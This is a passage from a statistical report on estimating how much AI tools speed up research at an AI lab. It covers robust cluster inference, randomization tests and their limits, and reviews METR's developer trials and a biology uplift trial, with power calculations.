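All these corrections assume that averages of team results at least roughly follow a bell curve. Taking logarithms makes this assumption more plausible, but a lab that wants to measure its total gains has to compare raw contributions.

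The effect of rare large results on a t-test depends on how the lab splits its teams. Suppose one of 20 treated teams has a result X far larger than all the others. The difference between the group averages is then about X/20. The standard error is also about X/20, because it comes almost entirely from the same team. The t-statistic is therefore close to 1, which is not significant however large X is. When the two groups are the same size, huge results mostly cause the lab to miss effects. If only four teams go without tools, false alarms are a greater risk, because such a small group usually has no large result and so looks slow.

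Müller's test deals with this by modelling the eight largest and eight smallest observations separately, using *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of how the biggest values in a sample behave. The average of the remaining observations follows a bell curve much more closely, since none of them is enormous. The test then combines the two parts. It is suitable for 50 or more independent clusters, or for 25 or more in a version that sets aside four observations at each end. With 40 teams, the second version would model eight teams separately and average the other 32.

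Müller's results also show that the ordinary t-test does poorly with a moderately heavy tail. At a tail exponent of 2.5, the error in its false-positive rate shrinks no faster than 1/n^0.25, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many clusters. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't improve on that rate when the exponent is between 2 and 3, but Müller's new test does. In simulations, the new test controlled false positives much better than existing methods, and its confidence intervals were only slightly longer when the tail was thin. But it requires a finite variance, so it would not be valid for data as heavy-tailed as the innovation records discussed earlier, whose tail exponents were all below 2.

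Unequal cluster sizes can create a heavy tail even when individual results have none. Sasaki and Wang explain that if the members of a cluster share a common influence, the cluster's total grows with its size, so a few huge clusters produce a few huge totals. The standard theory requires the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total sample size, to approach zero. In their survey of American men, this ratio is about 82 because of California. For 40 teams of 10 it is 0.25, but it would be 25 if one team had 100 of the 400 researchers. Sasaki and Wang propose giving less weight to large clusters and suggest combining this with the jackknife.

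*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) extends this work to a nominal 5% test that uses the 1.96 threshold when the variance is infinite. However many clusters there are, the true false-positive rate in the cases illustrated is 5.3% at an exponent of 1.75, 8.7% at 1.5 and 25% at 1.25. The wild cluster bootstrap also fails in these conditions. The problem seems to be common, since a formal test rejected the bell-curve approximation in 24 of 31 articles from two leading economics journals.

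Their main remedy is *score subsampling*. Subsampling in general means calculating the test statistic on many smaller sets of clusters and using the spread of these values to set the threshold. Score subsampling keeps the original estimate and works if the exponent is above 1. Their other method reweights clusters by size and works even when the exponent for cluster sizes is 1, but it changes what the analysis estimates.

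When a threshold of 1.96 produces too many false positives, any valid threshold must be higher, so subsampling has less power than the test it replaces. The theory also assumes many clusters. A lab with 40 teams could draw only small subsets, and most would contain no large win, so the method's guarantees may not apply.

The final table shows which methods keep their false-positive rate near or below 5% for trials of three sizes. MacKinnon and colleagues advise checking results with more than one method when there are 12 or fewer clusters, or when either group has six or fewer clusters, so the entries for 12 teams are less certain.

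| Method | 12 teams | 24 teams | 40 teams | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error with a t threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Even split, similar team sizes and spreads |
| Jackknife or bias correction, with reduced degrees of freedom | Usually | Yes | Yes | Several teams in each group; unreliable with two |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Usually, with six-value multipliers | Yes | Yes | No dominant team; almost no power if very few teams have tools |
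| Lau and Li's t-test | Yes | Yes | Yes | One treated team, a correct limit on its spread, bell-curve estimates |
| Müller's test | Too few teams | Too few teams | Four-value version only | Tail exponent above 2 |
| Score subsampling | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Tail exponent above 1 and many clusters |

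## Randomization tests across research teams

Most of the methods in the previous section need team results that roughly follow a bell curve, or more teams than a lab has. A *randomization test* needs neither. It calculates probabilities from the random draw the lab used to decide which teams got AI tools. The British statistician Ronald Fisher proposed the method in 1935.

### Fisher's procedure on eight teams

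Suppose a lab gives AI tools to four of eight teams, drawn at random, and measures after a year how far each team cut compute needs. The four teams with tools achieved cuts of 4, 6, 7 and 12%, and the four without achieved 1, 2, 3 and 5%. Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, break the test into four steps:

1. Calculate the gap between the two averages. Here it is 7.25 − 2.75 = 4.5 percentage points.
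2. Assume that the tools had no effect on any team. Each team would then have had the same result in either group, so the lab knows all eight results under any assignment.
3. Recalculate the gap for every way of choosing four teams out of eight. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways.
4. Find the share of the 70 assignments with a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This share is the p-value.

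| Gap between the two groups | Assignments | Share with a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2.9% |
| 4.5 points | 2 | 5.7% |
| 3.5–4 points | 10 | 20% |
| 2.5–3 points | 16 | 43% |
| 1.5–2 points | 18 | 69% |
| 0–1 point | 22 | 100% |

Swapping the team that achieved 4% with the team that achieved 5% is the only change that would widen the gap in favour of the tools. The assignment with that swap, the real assignment and the mirror images of both make up four of the 70 possible assignments, so the p-value is 0.057, just short of significance.

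With so few possible assignments, the p-value depends noticeably on whether the lab counts the real one. MacKinnon and colleagues give two formulas, one of which leaves it out. In the example, that formula gives 3/69, or 0.043, which makes the result significant. But if the tools did nothing, a lab using that formula would still announce an effect for four of the 70 possible draws, a false-positive rate of 5.7%. Counting the real assignment is safer. With 40 teams the choice hardly matters, because there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 of them. A computer can't try them all, so the lab samples perhaps 99,999 at random.

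The p-value is valid because, if the tools do nothing, the eight results are fixed numbers and only the draw is random. All 70 draws were equally likely, so the probability of getting one of the two with the largest gap was 2/70, whatever the eight numbers are, even if they come from a distribution with infinite variance. It also doesn't matter how alike the members of a team are, since the test moves whole teams between the groups. According to *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014), Donald Rubin saw the test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction". The lab assumes that the tools have no effect and rejects that assumption if it makes the observed gap too improbable.

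If the best team had cut compute needs by 60% instead of 12%, the p-value from an ordinary t-test would rise from 0.056 to 0.27, because one huge result inflates the standard error. The randomization test's p-value would stay at 0.057. MacKinnon and colleagues describe Young's 2019 reanalysis of 53 randomized experiments, in which many results originally reported as significant were no longer significant under randomization tests, especially where a few clusters or observations had a lot of influence.

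### The smallest possible p-value

The smallest p-value a randomization test can give is the share of possible assignments that tie for the most extreme result. When teams are split evenly, swapping the two groups gives the same difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of possible assignments. If the lab matches teams in pairs and randomizes only within each pair, k pairs have 2^k possible assignments.

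| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 teams against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.03 |
| 5 against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 against 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 4 matched pairs | 16 | 0.13 |
| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 0.06 |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 0.03 |

In a two-sided randomization test, a trial with three teams in each group cannot reach significance at the 5% level, even if every team with AI tools produces a hundred times as much as every team without them. Eight teams can reach it if they are split into two groups of four, but not if they are randomized within four matched pairs. The stricter 0.005 level that some guidelines recommend requires at least six teams in each group or nine matched pairs.

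If the lab didn't pair its teams before the draw, it can still use their past output. Wu and Ding explain that an analyst can group teams with similar records after the draw and shuffle the assignments only within each group. This typically raises power if the records predict the results. It also reduces the number of possible assignments, so it suits 40 teams better than eight.

With a single pilot team, the assignment has no mirror image, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the total number of teams. A lab with 40 teams that chose its pilot team at random can reach significance at the 5% level, but only if that team is among the two most unusual of the 40. If the tools double output, and the logarithms of output have the standard deviation of 0.8 used throughout, the test reaches significance about 13% of the time.

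### Five large wins

The low power in the pilot example is a general problem. A randomization test keeps false alarms rare for any distribution of results, but this doesn't improve its chance of detecting a real speedup.

Suppose the 40-team lab compares the total output of its two groups, and five teams have large wins of about the same size. The other 35 results are tiny by comparison, so the gap between the groups depends almost entirely on how the five wins are split. If the tools do nothing, the probability that all five winning teams are in the group with tools is:

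(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 0.0236

Doubling this probability to include the opposite split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047, just below the threshold. A four-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.34. The lab can therefore announce a speedup only if the teams with tools have all the large wins.

If the tools double the rate of large wins, each win has a two-thirds chance of coming from a team with tools. The probability that all five wins come from those teams is (2/3)^5, or about 13%, so the lab would miss a 2x speedup 87% of the time. It would miss a 3x speedup 76% of the time and a 5x speedup 60% of the time.

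| Teams with large wins | Split needed for significance | Its two-sided p-value | Chance of significance at a true 2x speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0.11 at best | 0% |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 0.047 | 13% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.020 | 9% |
| 7 | 7 to 0 | 0.008 | 6% |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 0.044 | 20% |

Going from five wins to six lowers the chance of detecting the speedup. A five-to-one split has a p-value of 0.18, so the lab needs all six wins to fall on the same side, instead of all five. The chance does rise as the number of wins grows further, but as calculated earlier, reaching 80% power takes about 68 wins.

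One enormous result is also a problem if it comes from a team without tools. In the eight-team trial, suppose the teams with tools achieve 4, 5, 6 and 7%, and the others achieve 1, 2, 3 and 60%. Every team with tools beats three of the four teams without them. But the average is 11 points higher for the teams without tools, and every other assignment produces a gap at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 1. The lab can largely avoid this by comparing the average logarithm of output instead of average output.

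### No effect on any team, or no effect on average

The second step of the procedure is to assume that the tools had no effect on any team, which is called *Fisher's null* or the sharp null. A lab usually cares more about the *weak null*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman favoured. Under the weak null, the average effect across teams is zero, so the tools could help half of the teams and hold back the other half. Rejecting Fisher's null shows only that the tools affected at least one team, which does not establish a speedup.

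The difference in averages is a reasonable test of either hypothesis when the groups are the same size and the lab has many teams, but otherwise it can find effects far too often. Suppose eight of the 40 teams have tools, which leave the average logarithm of output unchanged but double its standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.6. By the large-sample formulas in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013), a nominal 5% test would find an effect about 18% of the time, and about half of these findings would look like speedups. Chung and Romano also warn that such a test can get the direction of an effect wrong, so the lab could conclude that the tools speed teams up when on average they slow them down a little.

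If instead 32 teams have tools and eight do not, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.4%, and the test misses many real speedups. A lab that leaves only a few teams without tools is more likely to have this problem.

*Studentizing* the test reduces the problem. For each possible assignment, the lab calculates a t-statistic that allows the two groups to have different spreads, and compares these instead of the raw differences. The p-value is still exact for Fisher's null, and in large samples it is also right for the weak null. Chung and Romano prove the large-sample result for teams drawn independently from two populations. Wu and Ding treat the teams as fixed and only their assignment as random, which fits a lab that has no other teams to sample from. They find that false positives then occur no more often than the stated rate. In simulations reported in *Randomization Inference* (2024),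 the studentized test's rejection rate was approximately correct.

A lab would have difficulty meeting the large-sample requirement. Wu and Ding simulated trials with three or four treatment groups and found that five units per group were far too few for the theory to apply, but with 20 it nearly did. Both proofs also limit how heavy the tails of the outcome distribution can be. Chung and Romano require a finite variance, and Wu and Ding's conditions are stricter. The logarithm of a lab's output could satisfy these conditions, but output itself might not.

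An example by Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, shows how a small trial fails. In terms of research teams, six teams take part and three receive tools:

- Two teams produce nothing, with or without tools.
- Two produce nothing without tools and half a point with them.
- Two produce a full point without tools and half a point with them.

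The average effect is zero. But in two of the 20 possible draws, every team with tools produces half a point and every other team produces nothing, which is the largest gap possible with those results. A one-sided 5% test therefore finds a speedup 10% of the time. Studentizing would not help, because in those two draws the standard error is zero and the t-statistic is infinite.

The same paper proves that this cannot happen when outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a team had a large win, and the groups are equal in size. The ordinary test is then valid for the weak null at any sample size, so the five-wins p-value of 0.047 holds even if the tools create some wins and prevent as many others. A team that wins only with tools raises the measured effect by the same amount in either group, because it adds either a win with tools or a failure without them. Its contribution therefore doesn't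 depend on the random assignment, but the test treats the result as if it could have counted for either side, so it overestimates the role of luck.

The result also covers matched pairs. If the groups differ in size, doubling the one-sided p-value makes it valid. An older exact method tries every pattern of individual effects that fits the data and averages to zero, then takes the largest p-value. Sudijono and colleagues show that a single test has at least as much power as this method when the groups are the same size. In their simulations, the advantage was largest for rare outcomes.

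### An interval for the speedup

A p-value doesn't measure the size of the speedup, but the lab can get an interval for it by repeating the test for different speedups. To test a speedup of 2x, the lab divides the output of every team with tools by two. If the speedup is 2x, the adjusted results are what those teams would have produced without tools, so the lab can run Fisher's test on them. The 95% interval contains every speedup the test does not reject at the 5% level.

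In the eight-team trial, the lab divides the results of the four teams with tools by an assumed multiplier, then compares the two groups' average logarithms. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the four adjusted results are all above or all below those of the other four teams. They are all above if the multiplier is less than 0.8, because the worst result with tools is 4, the best without is 5, and 4/0.8 is 5. They are all below if it is more than 12, because the best result with tools is 12 and the worst without is 1. The interval therefore runs from 0.8x to 12x. Its actual confidence level is 97%, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

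The best single estimate is the speedup with the highest p-value. Wu and Ding show that this equals the ordinary estimate when the test uses the studentized statistic, so here it is 2.9x. For the 40-team trial, the interval would be close to the one from the earlier t-test formula.

The calculation assumes that the tools multiply every team's output by the same factor. If the factor varies, the studentized version still gives an approximately valid interval for the average effect on log output, provided there are enough teams.

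### Ranks instead of results

A lab that distrusts its largest results can replace every result with its rank, from 1 for the lowest output to 40 for the highest, and run the test on the ranks. This is called the *Wilcoxon test*. In the eight-team trial, the teams with tools have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the p-value is again 0.057. In the version where a team without tools achieved 60%, using ranks lowers the p-value from 1 to 0.34.

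Ranks don't change when the lab takes logarithms, so it does not have to choose a scale. Teams with no output are no longer a problem either, because they all share the lowest rank. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more teams than a t-test on the logarithms for the same power. With 40 teams, it would detect a 2x speedup about 74% of the time, compared with 76% for the t-test.

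But the Wilcoxon test measures something different, which is how often a randomly chosen team with tools would outperform a randomly chosen team without them. At a true 2x speedup in the lab example, this happens 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the tools do nothing. The test uses only the ranking of results, so a 60% cut counts no more than a 13% cut if either would be the best result of the year. In the earlier example of a tool that turned two more teams into large winners, the total rose 1.9x. A rank test would almost certainly miss that tool, because a team with it would beat one without it only 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

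Unequal spreads can also make a rank test misleading, but Chung and Romano cite studentized versions that correct this. They find tests of medians much less reliable. Without studentizing, a randomization test on the difference in medians is generally wrong unless the two distributions are the same, even when the groups are large and equal in size.

### Staggered start dates and volunteers

Many labs introduce new tools in stages, and they can still use a randomization test if they draw the start dates at random. Suppose a lab divides 40 teams into four waves of 10 and gives one wave access every three months. Each quarter it compares the teams that have the tools with the teams still waiting, and it averages these differences over the rollout. Then it reshuffles the start dates among the teams, keeps the results fixed and recalculates the average. There are about 5 × 10^21 ways to assign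 the waves, so the smallest possible p-value is far below the usual thresholds.

Studies of staggered policies usually assume *parallel trends*, meaning that early and late adopters would have improved at the same pace without the treatment. *Fit CATE Once* (2026) explains that an analysis based on randomized start dates doesn't need this assumption. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) found that randomization tests gave reliable results in simulations based on real data. The estimates in the 2021 paper depend on teams not changing their behaviour in anticipation of treatment. A team that expects tools in October might put off its best project until then, which would make the teams already using tools look faster by comparison. Fisher's test would correctly find that start dates mattered, but the lab would be wrong to call the whole difference a speedup.

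Lags limit what a rollout can show. The last wave gets its tools nine months after the first, after which every team has them. If the average lag is also nine months, the dilution formula given earlier implies that a true 2x speedup in the first wave would look like 1.37x by then, and later waves would show even less. The lab could leave more time between waves or use tests designed for delayed effects, such as Zhang and Zhao's, described in *Fit CATE Once*, though these tests can't make up for results that haven't arrived.

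A randomization test is not exact if teams volunteered for the tools or managers chose which teams got them, because the test treats all assignments as equally likely. Suppose managers give tools to the four of eight teams with the best records, and those teams are the best four again this year. The p-value is 0.029 even if the tools do nothing, and it would probably be as low next year. Shuffling the assignments cannot correct for this, because nobody knows how likely the managers were to choose each of the 70 possible groups of four. MacKinnon and colleagues say it is a common mistake to believe that these tests are always exact.

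An analyst can try to estimate the missing probabilities, as *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment* (2019) does with a Cox model, which estimates how a unit's characteristics affect its chance of adopting the treatment at each moment. If the model's true parameters were known, the test would have its usual guarantee for any number of units, but with estimated parameters the guarantee holds only in large samples. A lab would have to estimate them from at most 40 adoption dates, and the model would also need to include whatever made teams volunteer, such as a promising idea they had not yet mentioned to anyone.

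Randomizing among volunteers is easier. If 24 teams ask for the tools, the lab can randomly choose 12 to get them now and have the other 12 wait. The test is then exact for those 24 teams, but the 16 teams that didn't ask may not see the same speedup.

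## What randomized experiments have found

The experiments closest to a team trial randomized access to AI tools by task or by person, not by research team. They have far more units than a lab has teams, so they can detect much smaller effects, but they measure something narrower than the speedup of a lab's research.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. All 16 contributed regularly to large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The trial had four steps:

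1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and split any task that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, another contributor usually reviewed it, and the developer reported the time spent, including time on changes after the review.

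METR paid developers $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tools appear to have slowed them down. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), which is a speedup of 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x).

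The 19% comes from a regression that predicts the logarithm of a task's time from the coin flip and the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others. The forecasts also made the estimate more precise, as past output does in a team trial, because their correlation with the actual times was about 0.6. If the logarithms were equally correlated, the adjustment cut the standard error by a fifth, as much as adding 56% more tasks would have.

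The 16 developers supplied about 15 tasks each on average. The main confidence interval uses HC3 standard errors, which allow some tasks to be more variable than others but treat the tasks as independent, even when they came from the same developer. Becker and colleagues chose this approach because they randomized tasks rather than developers and had not drawn the developers at random from a larger population. On that view, the interval describes the effect on these 16 people. Generalizing to other developers also requires allowing for chance in who took part, by clustering the standard errors by developer.

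Clustered standard errors gave similar intervals, with or without corrections for few clusters. A bootstrap that resampled developers, and then tasks within each developer, gave a somewhat wider one. The choice of method matters because a standard error 13% larger would have put zero inside the interval. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.03, well above the 0.005 threshold that some guidelines recommend for new claims.

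Other checks changed the estimate only a little. The slowdown was 20% without the 25 early tasks that METR had randomized differently, and it stayed between 14% and 23% under extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. On the tasks with screen recordings, it was 25% using the recorded times and 24% using the times developers reported. The recordings also showed that developers used no AI in 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was not. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, and the effect of using it was probably a little larger.

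Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from their result, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large and mature. The AI models in the study are also now old.

### What assigning tasks gains and misses

The trial's confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale, so its minimum detectable speedup was about 1.25x. The trial had only 16 developers, while the hypothetical lab, with 40 teams, could not detect a speedup smaller than 2.1x. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences between developers largely cancelled out.

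If METR had instead told eight developers to use AI for everything and the other eight to avoid it, the minimum detectable speedup would have depended on the correlation between one developer's task times after adjusting for the forecasts. It would have been about 1.7x at a correlation of 0.3 and about 1.5x at 0.1. The true correlation was probably low, because Becker and colleagues found that knowing who did a task added little to predicting its time once they knew the forecast. The differences that remain between research teams after such an adjustment are probably larger, so a lab might gain more from randomizing tasks instead of teams. If each of the 40 teams supplied 50 small tasks as variable as METR's, the lab could detect a speedup of about 1.08x.

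Randomizing two-hour tasks measures the speedup of small tasks, which capture very little of the months of work behind a large win. Developers also chose their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. This stops them from making AI look good by splitting one task into several, but it also hides any effect of AI on which problems they choose. The experiment would miss the time saved if AI led a researcher to drop a bad idea two months early.

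METR also did not measure effects on colleagues. It counted the hours of the person who did the task but not the reviewer's, so AI-written code that took twice as long to check would not have changed the measured result. Useful code from a task done with AI could also speed up the same developer's next task without AI, which would hide part of the benefit.

The lab would still need an assumption about the rest of the job to convert task speed into research speed. In the formula Kwa used for Anthropic's code, doubling the amount of code raises a researcher's output only 1.4x if coding took half the researcher's time. Timing a fixed list of tasks still measures speed better than counting code does. With AI allowed, METR's developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time (p = 0.16), although they took longer to finish.

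### Why the 2026 update is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Developers | Tools | Change in task time | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
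| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of any speedup, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

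Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speedup of 1.9x. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial measures no speedup. If the developer submits it, METR's method still gives only about 1.26x, because it averages logarithms and weights every task equally, however long it takes. The 1.9x may also be too high, since the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task by hand.

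METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower than the true speedup. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

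An AI lab would probably face the same reluctance, since its staff use these tools every day. But it could draw the tasks from its own records, so that nobody could hold any back, and it could require staff to finish them. It would have more trouble stopping people from delaying or rushing the tasks they had to do without the tools.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, could improve compliance, and a fixed list of tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It expects this design to have less statistical power and to worsen selection bias among developers, because people who object to doing half their work without AI would object even more to doing all of it without AI.

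### Do some developers gain much more than others?

An average can hide very large gains for a few people or tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for such differences in METR's published data. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%.

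TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it gave a larger gap, and reported no measure of uncertainty. A rough calculation suggests the uncertainty is large. Combining METR's two estimates, weighted by their precision, also gives 6%, with an interval from about 16% faster to 5% slower. The standard error of a difference between two halves of this sample would be about 12 percentage points, so a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 14,000 tasks. The 25% is also the highest of 57 noisy estimates, and the highest of many such estimates is usually too high.

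TFD also tried a rough correction for the missing tasks and developers. It assumed that half were missing, with gains near the top of the observed range, and the estimate rose to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup and did not present the result as a best guess. The correction also can't include gains larger than any in the sample, such as the gain on the task that takes 20 hours by hand.

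The gap is consistent with the 2025 trial in one respect. Developers were not slowed down on the tasks where they expected the most help, even though they were too optimistic on average.

Another result from 2025 shows how easily small subgroups can mislead. Becker and colleagues grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent using Cursor. Beyond 50 hours, tasks were about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool mattered. But all of those tasks came from one developer. After publication, a second developer reported that they had misstated their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Including their tasks would have reduced the estimated speedup from 25% to roughly zero.

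### Larger gains in other coding experiments

Most earlier experiments found that AI helped. Becker and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2023), who found a 56% speedup, and a trial inside a company by Paradis and colleagues (2024), who found 21%. In both studies, the researchers set the tasks. Programmers in the 2023 study wrote a very basic web server, a common exercise that probably resembles much of the code AI models train on.

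Other studies measured developers' ordinary work and found increases of 14% to 51%, but in proxies (lines of code, code changes or pull requests).

Counting such things for individual developers suits a large company, which has many people to assign. If the logarithm of a developer's output had a standard deviation of 0.8, the same as for the hypothetical lab's teams, a trial would need about 1,200 developers to detect a 14% increase and about 120 to detect a 51% increase. Few AI labs could set aside 1,200 researchers for a trial, and many of those researchers would share code.

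### What a rare success does to a trial

Recruiting more people doesn't help much when the outcome is rare, as a biology experiment shows. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

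The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. About 5% of the group with AI completed all three, compared with 7% of the group without it, or roughly four people against five. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average novice's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4. The nine successes alone are compatible with a multiplier of about 0.2 to 2.8, so the narrower range presumably also draws on other results from the trial.

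The last column of the table shows the smallest effect that a trial with 76 people in each group would detect 80% of the time, calculated with the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately | 82% | 78% | 1.2x |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.4x |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 2.1x |
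| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 2.5x |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.3x |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 3.3x |

The trial had the same number of people in every row, but it was less able to detect effects when success was rarer. Detecting a doubling from 7% to 14% would have taken about 600 participants. A lab that counts large wins has the same problem with a smaller sample, 40 teams compared with Active Site's 153 people.

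Strong participants also seem to have mattered a great deal. If success on one task were independent of success on another, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks would predict that 2% of participants with AI and 1% without it completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, so the same few people probably succeeded at everything, and the result depended on which group they were assigned to.

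Active Site points out that people with AI did better on 16 of the 17 steps in the tasks. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a split that lopsided would occur less than one time in 3,000. But the same 153 people did all 17 steps, so a group that happened to be slightly more able would do better on nearly every step. The pattern is a reason to suspect a modest benefit, but it is much weaker evidence than the same result from 17 separate experiments.

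The trial was expensive for what it could show. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a post for METR by one of the trial's co-authors. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The co-author expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. An AI lab already employs the experts, but it still has to define success in new research.

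### Advice on sample size and moving baselines

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. Their 16 studies had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. A study of the median size, split into two groups of 55 independent people, can reliably detect an effect of about 0.54 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.8 on a natural-log scale, that would be a speedup of 1.5x. Only one of the people interviewed worked at an AI company, so the study offers little evidence about trials inside AI labs.

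*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for smaller effects, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when researchers have no better information. Detecting such effects at its stricter significance level of 0.005 takes 330 to 590 independent participants. For the hypothetical lab, these effects would be speedups of about 1.3x to 1.4x, and the participants would be teams. The paper also recommends randomizing whole groups where AI use would spread between people, and using about four times the sample to test whether AI helps some people more than others. Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow these guidelines turn out better.

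The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed had bigger worries than sample size. Several described how hard it is to keep AI away from a control group. Anyone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Their suggestions included monitoring AI use, blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. But excluding cheaters is risky, because they may be the ones who gain most from AI.

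The tools also change during a trial. One interviewee found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but the trial measures the effect of a changing set of tools. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the whole study. A lab with eight-month lags would then have to keep half its teams on last year's tools.

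One interviewee suggested using product launches that companies already stagger over several weeks or months. If technical limits decide who gets a tool first, the early and late groups can be compared almost as if they had been assigned at random. A research lab would do better to randomize the order, since its most eager teams may otherwise get the tool first.

Even a perfect trial measures AI against a baseline, and that baseline changes as AI tools become part of ordinary work. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, because many small changes in the baseline can hide a large change overall. Suppose a lab ran a 40-team trial each year for three years, comparing the latest tools with the previous year's. If every generation gave a true speedup of 1.3x, the total would be 2.2x. But a trial of that size detects a 1.3x speedup only about 17% of the time, so the lab would more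 likely than not get no significant result in any of the three years.

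## Before-and-after measures of a whole lab, and staff surveys

Most labs give new AI tools to everyone, which leaves no team without the tools to compare against. A lab can still compare its progress with its own past, or ask its staff how much the tools help.

Suppose the hypothetical lab gives AI tools to all 40 teams on 1 January. A year later, it divides their total contribution by the previous year's total. This before-and-after measure is more sensitive than a team trial because every team counts in both years. If the tools have no effect and a team's results in one year are unrelated to its results in the next, the ratio will fall between about 0.66x and 1.5x in 95% of cases. The minimum detectable speedup is about 1.8x, compared with 2.1x for the trial. If the spread between teams were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the minimum would be about 3x for both designs.

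The weakness is that the ratio includes the effects of everything else that changed. If the lab also hired 30% more researchers and doubled its compute, the rough formula used earlier for Anthropic (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) predicts a ratio of 1.6x even without AI tools.

### Dividing one slope by another

A lab may not know what each team contributed, but it has benchmark scores for the models it has trained. The *slope ratio* uses these scores to compare two periods:

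1. Score every model on a single index.
2. Plot the scores against the models' release dates.
3. Choose a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

The slope of a fitted line, in points per year, is:

slope = Σ(date − average date)(score − average score) / Σ(date − average date)²

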